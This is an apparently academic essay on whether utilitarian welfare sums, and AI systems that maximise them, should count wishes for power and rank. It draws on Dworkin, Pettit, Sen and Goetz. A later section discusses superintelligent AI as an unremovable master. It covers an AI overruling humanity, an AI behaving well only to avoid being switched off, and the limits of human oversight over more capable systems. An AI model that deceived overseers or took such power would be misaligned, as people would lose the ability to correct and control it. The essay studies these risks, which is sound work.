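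### Wishes about what other people get

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a much broader exclusion. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* summarizes his distinction between personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, and external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. On his view only personal preferences count, so my wish to be rich counts but my wish that you should be poor does not. Dworkin's example was a law school that admits only white students. A white applicant's support for the policy is a personal preference if he supports it because it improves his chances, and an external one if he supports it because he despises black people.

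Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting. Suppose that a council has one flat to give, and Ann wants it with a strength of 6 and Ben with a strength of 8. Ben should get it. But five neighbours dislike Ben, and each has a preference of strength 1 that Ann should have the flat. If the council counts their preferences, Ann wins by 11 to 8. Ben loses the flat because of what other people think of him, even though he wants it more than Ann does. The result would be the same if the neighbours had nothing against Ben and were simply fond of Ann, so Dworkin excluded preferences based on affection as well as those based on contempt.

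H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, denied that this was double counting. Each neighbour has one wish about the flat, and the council counts it once. Hart thought that ignoring it would be undercounting and would deny the neighbours equal concern and respect. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker called ignoring such wishes "half counting". A man who cares only about his own comfort would have all his wishes counted, while a nurse who cares mostly about other people would have most of hers ignored.

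Hart was right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin later explained that the phrase was only meant to summarize his argument, which concerns what equality requires. He asks us to imagine a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences fulfilled, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so they think the Nazi is wrong. Dworkin concluded that they contradict themselves if they give the Nazi's wish any weight.

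That conclusion is too strong. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) argues that if the Nazi's wish won because it satisfied preferences best overall, it would win for a utilitarian reason, which would undermine the Nazi's own claim that his theory is true. Dworkin's argument would also exclude the wishes of anyone with a rival theory of justice, including an egalitarian such as John Rawls. Chang agrees that a utilitarian can count such wishes without contradiction, but thinks this makes him something like an opinion pollster. He would have to sacrifice some people's interests to satisfy a political theory he believes is false, because it is popular.

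Hart takes equality to mean treating people's wishes equally, whatever they are about, while Dworkin takes it to mean that each person's share should not depend on how much others like or respect him. Dworkin's idea seems the better guide for dividing up goods, since Ben has done nothing to lose his claim to the flat.

### The price of ignoring concern for others

Ng excludes concern for others for a more technical reason. He writes a person's preferences as

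*u* = *w* + *a* × (the sum of everyone else's welfare)

where *w* is the person's own welfare and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much he cares about other people. Ng won't reveal his own *a*, since moral philosophers might find it shockingly small and economists might find it incredibly large. If the total already includes everyone's *w*, adding the second part of the formula includes other people's welfare again. Here the phrase "double counting" is accurate.

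For example, suppose Dan has five friends, each of whom cares about his welfare half as much as about their own, and Eve has no friends. One more unit of welfare for Dan adds 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 units to the sum of everyone's preferences, while one more for Eve adds 1. A doctor with a single dose of medicine should then give it to Dan even if it would do Eve three times as much good.

Ng's remedy is to add up welfare, by which he means happiness, and to leave out preferences. He explains in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999) that this still counts some effects of caring about others. If Dan's friends are happier when he recovers, their happiness counts, but any concern for him beyond its effect on their own feelings does not.

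The ruler's enjoyment therefore counts in full, but if he would be happier in the rich future and still prefers to rule, that preference gets no weight. The villagers' enjoyment also counts, and the total still rises by 50. Ng accepts this reasoning even for rape, which he thinks a society should forbid because the victims and those who live in fear lose more in total than the rapists gain. His reason for excluding pure concern for others is a good one, but it does not help a minority whose oppressors enjoy oppressing them.

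Dworkin's exclusion goes further than Ng's and has greater drawbacks. Chang points out that anyone who excludes favouritism must also exclude family feeling, because parents care more about their own children than about strangers. Harsanyi at first counted people's concern for family and friends among their personal preferences, but later accepted that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences. A doctor who followed this rule would treat Dan and Eve equally, but would also have to ignore the grief of a dead child's parents.

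Ignoring distress about how other people live can also remove some of the victim's protection. Suppose 1,000 people in other towns are distressed by what is happening to the servant, and each loses 0.1 units. Their combined loss of 100 turns the total from a gain of 50 into a loss of 50. If their distress is ignored, the total goes back to a gain of 50. But the servant could not rely on such sympathy, since people in other towns might equally be pleased that she accepts her low position.

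Baker proposed excluding only those external preferences that deny people's equal worth, which would keep most altruism in the total. But some people want to shut others out of certain jobs without thinking them any less valuable, and the legal philosopher Larry Alexander regards preferences of this kind as immoral in themselves. Baker's rule could also miss the wish for power, because a ruler may love giving orders and still believe that his subjects' lives matter as much as his own.

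### Laundering preferences

Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, proposes to "launder" people's preferences by removing the objectionable ones before anyone adds them up. He contrasts this input filter with an output filter, such as a constitutional right, which forbids certain results whatever the total. A right could free the servant, but the calculation would still have counted the villagers' pleasure in commanding her as a reason to keep her in service. Goodin thinks counting that pleasure harms her even if she is freed, because people's self-respect and dignity suffer when society officially accepts other people's mean motives.

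A utilitarian could try to deal with this by counting the servant's humiliation as a further harm. If she loses another 20 units, the total rises by 30 rather than 50. But a village of 71 people would still outweigh her losses, so protecting her dignity would again depend on the size of the village. Goodin's argument supports a real exclusion only if some insults are wrong however many people would enjoy them, and a strict utilitarian will not accept that.

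Goodin's practical suggestion is modest. He would extend parliaments' existing rules against insulting the monarch or other members to protect groups of citizens. Legislators could no longer defend a bill in the chamber on racist grounds, though they could still vote for it. He concedes that this would be little more than a polite fiction, but thinks that gestures matter a great deal to people's dignity. If an AI added up everyone's welfare and acted on the total, ignoring a wish could change what the AI did, so it would be more than a gesture.

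Goodin also thinks that people often launder their own preferences. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters lose little by voting for what they think is right. He cites evidence that American voters reward politicians for improvements in the national economy more than for improvements in their own finances. He adds that people may agree to ignore wishes for positional goods, because they see that competing for these goods is self-defeating.

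But the villagers have no such reason, because none of them will ever be the servant. Goodin recognizes that majorities will never need the same protection from some permanent minorities. He thinks only moral principle can explain why majorities put up with rules that protect those minorities.

### Is the wish for power personal or external?

The wish for power does not fit neatly into Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences. The participants who paid to choose in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment had no preference about what the strangers got. They wanted an opportunity for themselves, and Dworkin's definition of a personal preference includes opportunities.

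Dworkin could reply that a chance to settle other people's affairs is not the kind of opportunity he meant. But Chang points out that Dworkin never says what counts as a good. If goods include everything a person wants, every external preference becomes personal, since the neighbours could say that they want to enjoy a street without Ben. If goods include only physical and sensory experiences, the distinction between personal and external preferences is clear, but then even a wish to do useful work might not count as personal.

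Chang's discussion of personal preferences that rest on external ones helps answer this question. One example is an ascetic who consumes little so that other people can have more. Another is environmentalists who spend their evenings sorting rubbish because they think it right. Dworkin would ignore the ascetic's preference because it depends on a view about what others should have. Chang objects that a planner who ignored such preferences would have a reason to make the ascetic consume more and the environmentalists recycle less. He would count people's convictions about their own lives but ignore convictions they want to impose on others. For example, a person's wish not to see pornography in the street would count, but a wish to stop a neighbour from reading it at home would not.

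The ruler's wish is partly about his own life and partly about other people's. He may like demanding work, ceremonies, being asked for advice and seeing his plans succeed, and his wishes for these things should count like anyone else's. He also wants people to obey him when they would rather not. On Chang's principle, this wish gives nobody a reason to make them obey, because it is about how they live.

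This argument doesn't apply to Ann's wish for the flat, even though Ben loses out if she gets it, because her wish is not about him. If he found a better flat across the road, she would be just as pleased with hers. The villagers want the servant's obedience, so their wish would be frustrated if she found a better life elsewhere.

Plenty of harmless wishes also depend on other people. A singer wants an audience and a conductor wants an orchestra, but both can get what they want from people who are glad to be there. The best distinction is therefore between power that people willingly accept and power over people who do not accept it. A wish for the first kind can count, but a wish for the second should get no weight when deciding whether to subject someone to that power, even if the wish is strong, sincere and free from malice. The reason for excluding it is the principle that each person's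 life is their own, which utilitarians can adopt but cannot derive from adding up welfare.

Excluding the wish for power has a limited effect. Suppose that 0.7 of each villager's gain comes from the servant's cooking and cleaning, and only 0.3 from commanding her. If we ignore the 0.3, the villagers still gain 70 and the servant loses 50, so the total rises by 20. If the housework were worth only 0.4 to each villager, the total would fall by 10. The exclusion protects people who are dominated for the sake of power, but people who are exploited for comfort need further protection, such as a right to refuse.

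### When everyone would prefer the same thing

Sen proved in 1970 that even a minimal respect for private choice can conflict with what everybody prefers. His example was a single copy of a book that one man thinks indecent. In a version described by Sen and Williams, Mr A does not want to read the book, but he wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. The full conflict arises if Ms B would like to read it herself, but would be even more amused if the disapproving Mr A had to. Their rankings are then as follows.

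| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A | Nobody reads it | He reads it | She reads it |
| Ms B | He reads it | She reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each of them decides only whether to read the book when the other does not. Mr A prefers that nobody reads it to reading it himself, so "nobody" is better than "he reads it". Ms B prefers reading it herself to nobody reading it, so "she reads it" is better than "nobody". But both prefer "he reads it" to "she reads it", so "he reads it" is better by the rule that what everyone prefers is better, which economists call the Pareto principle. Each outcome is worse than one of the others, so none is best. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle cannot hold universally.

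The economist James Mirrlees proposed ignoring some meddlesome preferences. He thought that Mr A "could just decide not to be unhappy" about what Ms B reads. If we drop each person's wishes about what the other reads, the conflict disappears, because Mr A only wants not to read the book himself and Ms B only wants to read it herself. Mirrlees admitted that this requires a rather elastic sense of "utility", and Sen and Williams question whether a theory that redefines its central term this way is still utilitarianism.

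Mirrlees's proposal is stronger than the reason he gives for it. Mr A may be unable to stop minding what Ms B reads, and a man who has loved power for thirty years can't simply decide to stop. A better reason is that her reading is her own business, however Mr A feels about it. The same reason applies to the wish to rule people against their will, which would interfere with their lives much more.

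However, ignoring a wish can also block an arrangement that everybody wants. Suppose that each of the 100 villagers, who gain 1 unit from commanding the servant, offers her something worth 0.6 units to both the villager and her. She gains 60 units and loses 50, so she is 10 better off, and each villager is 0.4 better off. All 101 people prefer this to having no servant. But if we leave out the villagers' pleasure in commanding her, they appear to lose 60 while she gains 10, so the arrangement appears to lower total welfare by 50. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell use conflicts of this kind to argue that anyone who cares about fairness as well as welfare must sometimes favour rules that make everyone worse off.

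Chang's solution is to give unanimous agreement priority and to apply principles of fairness only when people's preferences conflict. People can then trade away their rights. Mr A could agree to read the book if Ms B promises not to, and the servant could accept the villagers' money. If she refuses, the villagers' wish to command her counts for nothing, however many of them there are. Her agreement protects her only if she could have refused, and it also matters a good deal whether she can change her mind later.

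## Does it matter whether the power is accountable?

A servant who could have refused the villagers' offer, and who can leave if they treat her badly, has some power over them in return. Citizens have similar power over a mayor they can vote out. If power over others is objectionable mainly when its holder answers to nobody, the wish for power may deserve some weight, provided that accountable power like the mayor's would satisfy it.

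Four invented cases show what accountability changes. A mayor decides to build a prison at the end of Rosa's street. A father sends his six-year-old son Tom to bed at eight. In ancient Rome, a kindly master lets his slave Davus choose his own work and live where he likes, and has never hit him. Another master beats his slave Syrus most days.

Few people would change places with Davus, even though he has more day-to-day freedom than Tom and, unlike Rosa, does not have to live next to a prison. Yet if people can complain only of how others actually treat them, Davus has no complaint, unlike Syrus, who can complain of the beatings.

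### Why a kindly master's slave is not free

In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Philip Pettit explains what is wrong with Davus's position using the Roman idea that a free person is someone without a master. He says one agent dominates another in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. Davus's master never interferes but could, so Davus can move to another town only because his master is willing to let him. Pettit's modern example is a worker whose employer could sack her for her opinions but lets her speak freely at election time, which gives her what he calls latitude rather than liberty.

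Philosophers who think of freedom as non-domination call themselves republicans, after Rome. Pettit, one of them, wants protection for the basic liberties rather than from every nuisance. These are choices that are important for living well in a given society and that everyone can have at the same time, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. By his "eyeball test", people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear the other's power or defer to it. Davus may be bold enough to look his master in the eye, but he fails the test because he has good reason to be afraid.

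If the master could free Davus and does not, he personally wrongs him. If the law forbids him to free his slaves, he may be blameless, but Davus still has a complaint. Pettit notes that a complaint about domination sometimes has no offender, only someone who could put things right, usually the state.

Republicans traditionally call the master's power "arbitrary", but disagree about what that means. In *What is arbitrary power?*, Arnold and Harris (2017) discuss three views. On the first, power is arbitrary if nothing constrains it; on the second, if the people subject to it do not control it; and on the third, if nothing forces it to serve their interests. Arnold and Harris object to all three, but the views are useful for comparing the four cases.

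| Who has the power | Do effective rules limit it? | Do those subject to it control it? | Must it serve their interests? | What they can complain of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | Yes | Yes, with other voters | Largely | A bad or unfair decision |
| Parent | Partly | Not while the child is small | Partly | Neglect, cruelty, or more power than care requires |
| Kindly owner | No | No | No, though he chooses to | Being owned |
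| Cruel owner | No | No | No | Being owned, and the cruelty |

The parent is the hardest case. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reports Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should be able to dominate their children to some extent. Removing every chance for parents to misuse power would also deprive children of good care and intimacy, so Gheaus recommends the arrangement that involves the least domination. Tom cannot hold his father to account, but relatives, teachers and courts can do it for him, and his father's power will end when Tom grows up. Davus is an adult and needs no one to decide for him, though slave-owners have often claimed that their slaves were like children.

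The mayor interferes with Rosa more than Davus's master interferes with him. Pettit thinks she can still be free if citizens control the state well enough. For that, they must be free to leave the country. Officials must treat like cases alike, which probably requires independent courts. Citizens must also be able to vote officials out and challenge their decisions in court, in the media and on the streets. If the system works, Rosa has good reason to think it was just tough luck that the prison came to her street. This holds even if the mayor dislikes her, provided the system would have put the prison there anyway.

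### Is the complaint about power or about rank?

Elizabeth Anderson argued in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999) that egalitarians had focused too much on compensating people for bad luck and should instead aim for a society in which nobody oppresses anyone else and people relate to one another as equals. For her, two people are equals when each accepts an obligation to justify his actions by principles acceptable to the other. The mayor owes Rosa such a justification, even if it doesn't convince her. Davus's master owes him none, and would still owe him none if he shared his income with Davus.

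In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny thinks the basic complaint is about inferiority, because everyone has a claim against other people setting them beneath someone else in a social hierarchy. One person can rank above another by having power over him, by having more power over third parties, or by getting more respect and courtesy for no good reason. Kolodny finds such inequalities less objectionable when they are brief, easy to escape or limited to one part of life. A football referee, for example, commands the players for ninety minutes and has no authority over them outside the match.

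Pettit and Kolodny disagree most about power that nobody notices. As Pettit describes Kolodny's view, power makes someone inferior only if it registers with the people involved, for example if the stronger person uses or welcomes it, or the weaker one feels fear or gratitude. Pettit's test case is Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, who has legal power over his wife Nora. If Torvald felt only goodwill toward her and regretted having the power, she would not be his inferior in Kolodny's sense, but Pettit thinks he would still dominate her.

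A clearer example is the head of an undiscovered secret police who could have anyone arrested but has not yet done so. Nobody fears him because nobody knows he exists. His neighbours surely have a complaint, and Pettit's account explains it better than Kolodny's does. Kolodny's account better explains what is wrong with a caste whose members have no power over anyone but expect others to step aside for them. The wish for power can likewise exist apart from the wish for rank, as it did in Gidseg's subjects, who bought power even when their partner would not know about it.

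### How much does a very unlikely danger matter?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely other people are to interfere. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) explain in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* that on this view a possible interference counts in proportion to its probability. So Davus is less free than his neighbours because his master's mood can change. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each year there is a 2% chance that his master turns cruel or dies and leaves him to someone cruel. The chance of this happening within thirty years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

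Pettit objected that a slave could then free himself by flattery, since a flattered master is less likely to interfere. *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (Moen 2023) presents Kramer's answer, in which a bully will not let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest grovels. Grovelling gets Ernest the apple, but not the option of eating it without grovelling. Kramer measures a person's overall freedom by the combinations of actions open to them, and the bully has removed many of Ernest's. Probability can therefore explain most of what is bad about having a master, even a kindly one.

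The two sides still disagree about a slave whose master is extremely unlikely ever to interfere. Republicans say the slave is unfree. Their critics say that the slave has a good deal of freedom, and that such masters hardly exist.

Carter and Shnayderman also argue that if mere possibility is enough to make people unfree, nobody is free. For example, any man's wife could stab him with a kitchen knife while he naps. They direct this example at two other philosophers rather than Pettit, because he counts only power that people can use with impunity, and a murderer usually faces punishment. They object to Pettit's view on the grounds that it is always possible for some group to seize the state and then do as it likes with everyone.

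Pettit replies that an agent who can interfere is different from the possibility that such an agent will come to exist. Davus's master can sell him tomorrow. The people who might one day seize the state have no shared plan and no reason to expect one another's support, so they are not yet a group with power over anyone. In an example Pettit takes from Frank Lovett, drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they cannot jointly attack cyclists because they have no plan for doing so. Pettit thinks we should worry about a coup in proportion to its probability. Davus should worry in the same way about his master turning on him, but he also has a complaint about the power itself, however unlikely his master is to use it.

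This is a good answer to the point about coups, but it does not show how serious the complaint about power is once the danger is tiny. People asked to imagine a perfectly safe master may keep worrying about real ones. Among humans, the question seldom affects what anyone should do. As Moen argues, reliable legal rights both make interference less likely and allow people to pass the eyeball test, so the two sides recommend much the same institutions. They would disagree more about a ruler that was both extremely powerful and extremely reliable.

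### The wish to rule and the wish not to be ruled

The case against counting the ruler's wish to rule may seem to exclude his subjects' wish not to be ruled as well. Both wishes are partly about other people, so a broad rule like Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences seems to remove both. Nobody's wishes would then count for or against his having power.

A natural answer is that everyone can be free from domination at once, but not everyone can dominate. MacRae notes in *Does domination require unequal power?* that many political philosophers treat domination as a kind of unjust inequality of power, which would mean that two people could not dominate each other. Even if two neighbours with equally strong private armies could each interfere with the other at will, neither would have what the ruler wants, because neither could count on being obeyed.

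A society can promise all its members freedom from domination, but not mastery over others. This difference does not settle which wishes should count. Only one runner can win a race, but nobody would ignore a runner's wish to win for that reason. The wish that everyone follow one religion would come true for all if everyone converted, but that does not entitle anyone to impose the religion.

Republicans can add that freedom from domination is a claim, meaning something a person may demand of others no matter how much she wants it. Suppose Davus's master has treated him so well that he no longer minds having an owner. If his freedom mattered only because he wanted it, his master's mild wish to keep him would now outweigh it. But if he has a claim to freedom, his contentment makes him less likely to press that claim without weakening it. The ruler may say he has a claim too, perhaps by birth.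 Anderson's standard would require him to justify it by principles his subjects could accept, and his love of ruling them is not such a principle.

Someone who counts only preferences will ask where claims come from. The best answer is probably that each person's life is their own, which was also the reason for ignoring the villagers' wish to command their servant. This principle supports the subjects' wish to run their own lives, but not the ruler's wish to run their lives for them. Their wish would come true if he left the country for good, because they need nothing from him, but his would fail if they all left.

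Whether subjection harms the subject depends partly on the theory of welfare. Pettit holds that people can be dominated without ever finding out, and a hedonist will see no harm in a power that nobody feels. A desire theorist will see harm only if the person wants to be free of the power, or would want to be if fully informed, and a contented Davus might not. An objective list theorist will see harm if control over one's own life is on the list. Subjection therefore harms most people on most theories, but larger gains can outweigh that harm, as the villagers' gains outweighed their servant's loss.

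So the protection has to come from the claim that nobody should be able to do to a person what the invented ruler can now do to his subjects. Everyone can have that claim at the same time, and it does not excuse people from obeying laws they share in controlling. The ruler would probably hate obeying such laws in the rich future, but he would have the same claim there as everyone else.

### Could accountable office satisfy people who want power?

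Accountability leaves much of a person's power intact. An elected mayor still decides where the prison goes and gives orders to thousands of employees, and people who voted against her obey her. But she cannot safely ignore objections, persecute people she dislikes or stay in office as long as she wants.

One of Kolodny's conditions for officials not to be the superiors of other citizens is that they use their power only for impersonal reasons, such as public safety. A mayor who enjoys making decisions can meet this condition as long as her enjoyment does not affect what she decides. If she puts the prison on Rosa's street for the pleasure of overruling Rosa, she violates it. Her enjoyment can therefore count as a benefit of having the job, but it gives nobody a reason to obey her.

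Whether elected office is an adequate substitute for unaccountable power depends on what people want from power. Someone who likes making decisions that matter to others can do a lot of that in office. But Adam Smith described slaveholders as hating to have to persuade people, which a candidate for mayor must do constantly. The invented ruler might turn down an elected post in the rich future for the same reason.

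The experiments offer only indirect evidence. In the six-country study, people who paid more to choose also tended to view unchecked leaders more favorably, so some of them might find accountable office disappointing. But they paid to choose between two outcomes that the researchers had fixed in advance, which suggests that people can enjoy power even within tight limits.

None of these experiments varied whether the strangers could hold the decider to account, but a small change would test this. Experimenters could let the strangers replace the decider after seeing her choice in some rounds but not in others. If people paid almost as much for power when they could be replaced, accountable power would probably satisfy most of them. Any difference in what they paid would measure how much they value being unaccountable.

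Elected offices are scarce, however. Suppose a country of 5 million adults has 5,000 elected posts, and each person serves a single five-year term. Over fifty years, 50,000 people could hold a post, or about one in every hundred adults. In the six-country study, 41% of participants would pay to choose for others. Most people who like power would therefore have to settle for coaching a team, chairing a committee or running a shift, which may be enough to satisfy a taste worth 14 pence.

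### Would a friendly AI be a master?

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's argument to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than people in almost every field. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Many researchers have since asked how to make such an AI friendly. Sparrow thinks friendliness would not be enough, because even a kind owner has power over a pet. If an AI could interfere in our lives whenever it wanted, we would be in Davus's position however well it treated us.

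Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator even if it interfered only for our own good. The AI could instead ask people what they want and then do it, much as a civil service carries out the decisions of parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this reply, but he thinks that power is compatible with freedom only if people can stop its use when they are not convinced by the reasons given for it, in the last resort by overthrowing the government. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that people could not overthrow a superintelligent AI.

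Designers might also try to build an AI that could never want to harm us. Sparrow admits that this possibility pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits. He doubts that designers could do it, and warns that if they made an AI's motives unchangeable, any mistake they had made about people's interests would become permanent too.

Luck replies that the same argument would make it bad for God to exist. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in our lives at will, and we could never remove him. Anyone who would be glad if such a God existed must therefore reject part of Sparrow's argument, and Luck suggests rejecting the assumption that we should want to be completely free. He imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every rival civilization in the galaxy. An AI that could overrule us would prevent this, unlike one that could never act against our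 interests. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to interfere for the right reasons. He cites Gheaus on parents to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, without claiming that adults are like children.

The comparison with God will not persuade everyone. The journalist Christopher Hitchens compared God to a dictator and was glad not to believe in him. The galaxy example is more persuasive, but it concerns harm to others. Nobody has a basic liberty to destroy other civilizations, since not everyone could exercise that liberty at once. The example is a reason to want an AI that can stop us from attacking others, but hardly a reason to want one that can also decide where we live and whom we marry. Luck himself is not confident that a superintelligence would interfere only for the right reasons.

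Carter and Kramer's view supports a different reply to Sparrow. If the AI were almost certain never to interfere, people would lose hardly any freedom by living with it. The question would then be how anyone could know that it was so unlikely to interfere. Thirty years of kindness from a human master who could have been cruel at any time is fairly good evidence that he will stay kind. The same record is weaker evidence about an AI that people could have switched off for most of those years, because it may have behaved well only to avoid being switched off.

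According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks that only individual humans can rank above one another, so a citizen cannot be inferior to a government department. If so, nobody could be inferior to an AI either. Sparrow's comparison with pets would then be wrong about our status, though it could still be right about the AI's power over us. The invented ruler might prefer an AI government to an elected one, because he would not have to take orders from people who used to obey him.

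Accountability to people is hard to maintain when the ruler is much more capable than they are. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares a superintelligent AI with an independent central bank, which answers to legislators because they can change its mandate and occasionally do. A legal right to override the AI would mean little if people could not use it in practice. Reformers can replace officials or rewrite their powers, but this cannot close a gap in capability. But domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so people would still gain by keeping some decisions out of an AI's reach or by dividing power among several systems that check one another.

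Making the AI obedient creates another difficulty. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that if highly capable AIs acted on their own idea of virtue, people would not fully control whether they flourished. Subordinate AIs would reduce this danger, but they would give some people more control and would be easier to steer into unsafe behaviour. An AI that obeyed only the invented ruler could replace his generals, police and tax collectors, whom he now has to keep content because they can refuse his orders. His subjects would then lose one of the few checks on his power.

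## Can an AI satisfy wishes for rank that cannot all be met?

An AI that obeyed only the invented ruler could keep him in power, but one that served everybody would also have to serve his subjects, some of whom may want to rule as well. Phil Goetz, whose 2010 LessWrong post started the argument about ancient kings, concluded that no AI could satisfy everyone who wants to rule.

### Goetz's argument

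Goetz had been reading memoirs by the actor George Hamilton and the film producer Bob Evans, which describe people rich enough to do almost anything. Some of them mostly liked having things, such as antique cars they could enjoy in private. Others mostly liked being more important than everyone else, and might order a hotel to wake its head chef at three in the morning to cook them five courses. Goetz thought the very rich didn't care how long their yachts were as long as no one else's was longer.

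Stories about film stars are poor evidence of how common each kind of wish is, and Goetz said he had done no study. But his argument only needs some people to want rank for its own sake. It has five steps:

1. People value some things for their own properties and others for how they rank among things of the same kind.
2. An AI would find it difficult to satisfy everyone's wishes of the non-positional kind, but it could in principle succeed.
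3. It cannot satisfy everyone's wish to rank above other people, because it can raise one person only by lowering another.
4. It may not replace this wish with a more convenient one, because its task is to give people what they value.
5. An AI with this task must therefore fail some of the people who value rank.

Goetz answered several objections to the ban on replacing the wish for rank. One is that people want rank only for what it brings. He replied that some people keep gathering status when they could use it to get something else. Another objection is that these people have fallen into a bad habit and mistaken a means for an end. Goetz had some sympathy with this, but he asked how an AI would tell such mistakes from real values. Harsanyi's account of how means become ends does not supply a test, since an engineering student can come to love mathematics for its own sake in the same way.

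An AI might also try to give everyone the feeling of high rank without giving anyone low rank. Goetz argued that this is impossible if computer programs can be conscious, because the formal structure of a person's values would then determine what he experiences, and removing the zero-sum part of that structure would destroy the value. This argument is weaker than the others because, as Bentham noted, the pleasure of power comes from believing that one has it. A million people could each enjoy believing that they were first, even though the AI could not make the belief true for all of them.

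Goetz showed that nobody can fully satisfy everyone's wish for rank, so an AI that counts this wish has to choose how far to satisfy each person's. He also concluded that reconciling all human values would not be much easier than reconciling all possible values. That overstates the difficulty, because people who compete for rank still agree in wanting health, food and long lives, and an AI could supply those even though it could not make everyone first.

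### What a sum does with rank

Suppose three people compete for rank, and first place is worth 2 units of welfare, second place 1 and last place 0. If all three care about rank equally, the total is 3 whoever comes first. More generally, if *n* people each care about rank with intensity *a*, and the *k*th place is worth *v*ₖ, then rank contributes

*a* × (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ)

to the social total. This number is the same for every possible order of the *n* people, so it cannot make one order better than another. An AI that maximized the sum could leave rank out of its calculations and still make all the same choices.

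An AI would still have a reason to care about how people compete. If each of the three loses 1 unit of welfare by trying to come first, the total falls from 3 to 0, and somebody still comes last. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) argues that some positional competitions are worse than others, and an AI could steer people towards the less wasteful ones.

The result changes if some people care more about rank than others do. Suppose one person cares with intensity 5 and the other two with intensity 1.

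| Place of the person who cares most | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 | 11 |
| Second | 5 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 | 7 |
| Last | 5 × 0 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 | 3 |

Total satisfaction is highest when the people who crave rank most get the top places. If rank brings power, a utilitarian AI would therefore tend to put the most power-hungry people in charge, unless the damage they did outweighed their satisfaction. It would also reward pretence, since someone whose craving had an intensity of 1 would take first place if he convinced the AI that it was 6. Someone who actually cultivated the craving would have an even better claim.

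Designers could prevent this by giving everyone's wish for rank the same weight, however strong it is. The rank terms would then drop out again, but the AI would ignore a real difference between a person who would be heartbroken to come last and one who would hardly care.

Taking turns is fairer than keeping fixed places. If the three people care equally and keep their places for three years, they end up with 6, 3 and 0 units. If they rotate, each ends up with 3. The plain sum is 9 in both cases, so it cannot favour rotation, but the sum of square roots, which gives more weight to the badly off, rises from about 4.2 to 5.2. Goetz suggested a variant in which people take trips near the speed of light, so that their time at the top would seem longer to them than their time at the bottom.

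He also joked that an average utilitarian would do best to kill everyone except one man and one woman. If only first place is worth anything, the average value of rank among *n* people is 1/*n* of the value of being first. This average rises as the population shrinks, and the last man and woman would each be first of their sex.

### Dividing up power

Unlike places in a ranking, power can be divided equally. Suppose four people divide a fixed amount of it, and each person gets a share *s* between 0 and 1. The best division depends on how the value of a share grows with its size. The table gives the total value to all four people.

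| Value of a share | Four equal shares | Two people with half each | One ruler with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*s* | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| *s* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *s*² | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

If value is the square root of a person's share of power, the first bit of power adds the most value and each further bit adds less. A quarter share is worth half as much as the whole, so equal shares give the highest total. If value is the square of the share, a quarter share is worth only a sixteenth as much as the whole, and the total is highest with a single ruler. If value is proportional to the share, the division doesn't affect the total.

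Four people who each valued a share of power at the square of its size would even agree to draw lots for complete power. A quarter share is worth 0.0625 to each of them, but a one-in-four chance of complete power is worth 0.25 on average. After the draw, three of them would be subjects of someone they could not remove.

This calculation leaves out what it is like to be ruled. Suppose living under the ruler makes each of the other three people worse off by 0.3 units. The total under one ruler is then 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is less than the total of 0.25 from equal shares, and the lottery is no longer attractive either. In this example, having a ruler is worse than equality whenever it makes each subject worse off by more than 0.25. The total amount of power over others also need not be fixed, since there is less of it to divide in a society where everyone has strong rights.

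None of the experiments on the taste for power shows which curve most people have. The invented ruler's taste may be closer to the square, since an equal who shared the throne could refuse him. The taste of someone satisfied with a vote on a committee is closer to the square root. An AI that counted both tastes without adjusting them might give the ruler a large share because he gets so little from a small one.

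### What stays scarce in Bostrom's utopia

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if they developed superintelligence safely, governed it well and no longer needed to work. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that AI could do almost anything better than people could, including improving people's minds and bodies. For example, exercise would be pointless if tiny machines could make people fit in their sleep.

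Bostrom recognizes that even this much technology could not supply everything. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel names positional goods and control over other people as exceptions. Not everyone can come first in a contest, and only a despot can control everyone else. The invented ruler would miss these same two things in the rich future. Schwitzgebel says Bostrom discusses these limits but underplays their importance.

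According to Readsome's summary of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom says one reason people might keep working amid abundance is that they care about their standing relative to others. A billionaire's yacht feels smaller when his neighbour buys a bigger one. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* adds that people will probably still enjoy outdoing one another once AI is better than all of them at art, music and sport. Chess players still care about beating other people, although no human can beat the best computers.

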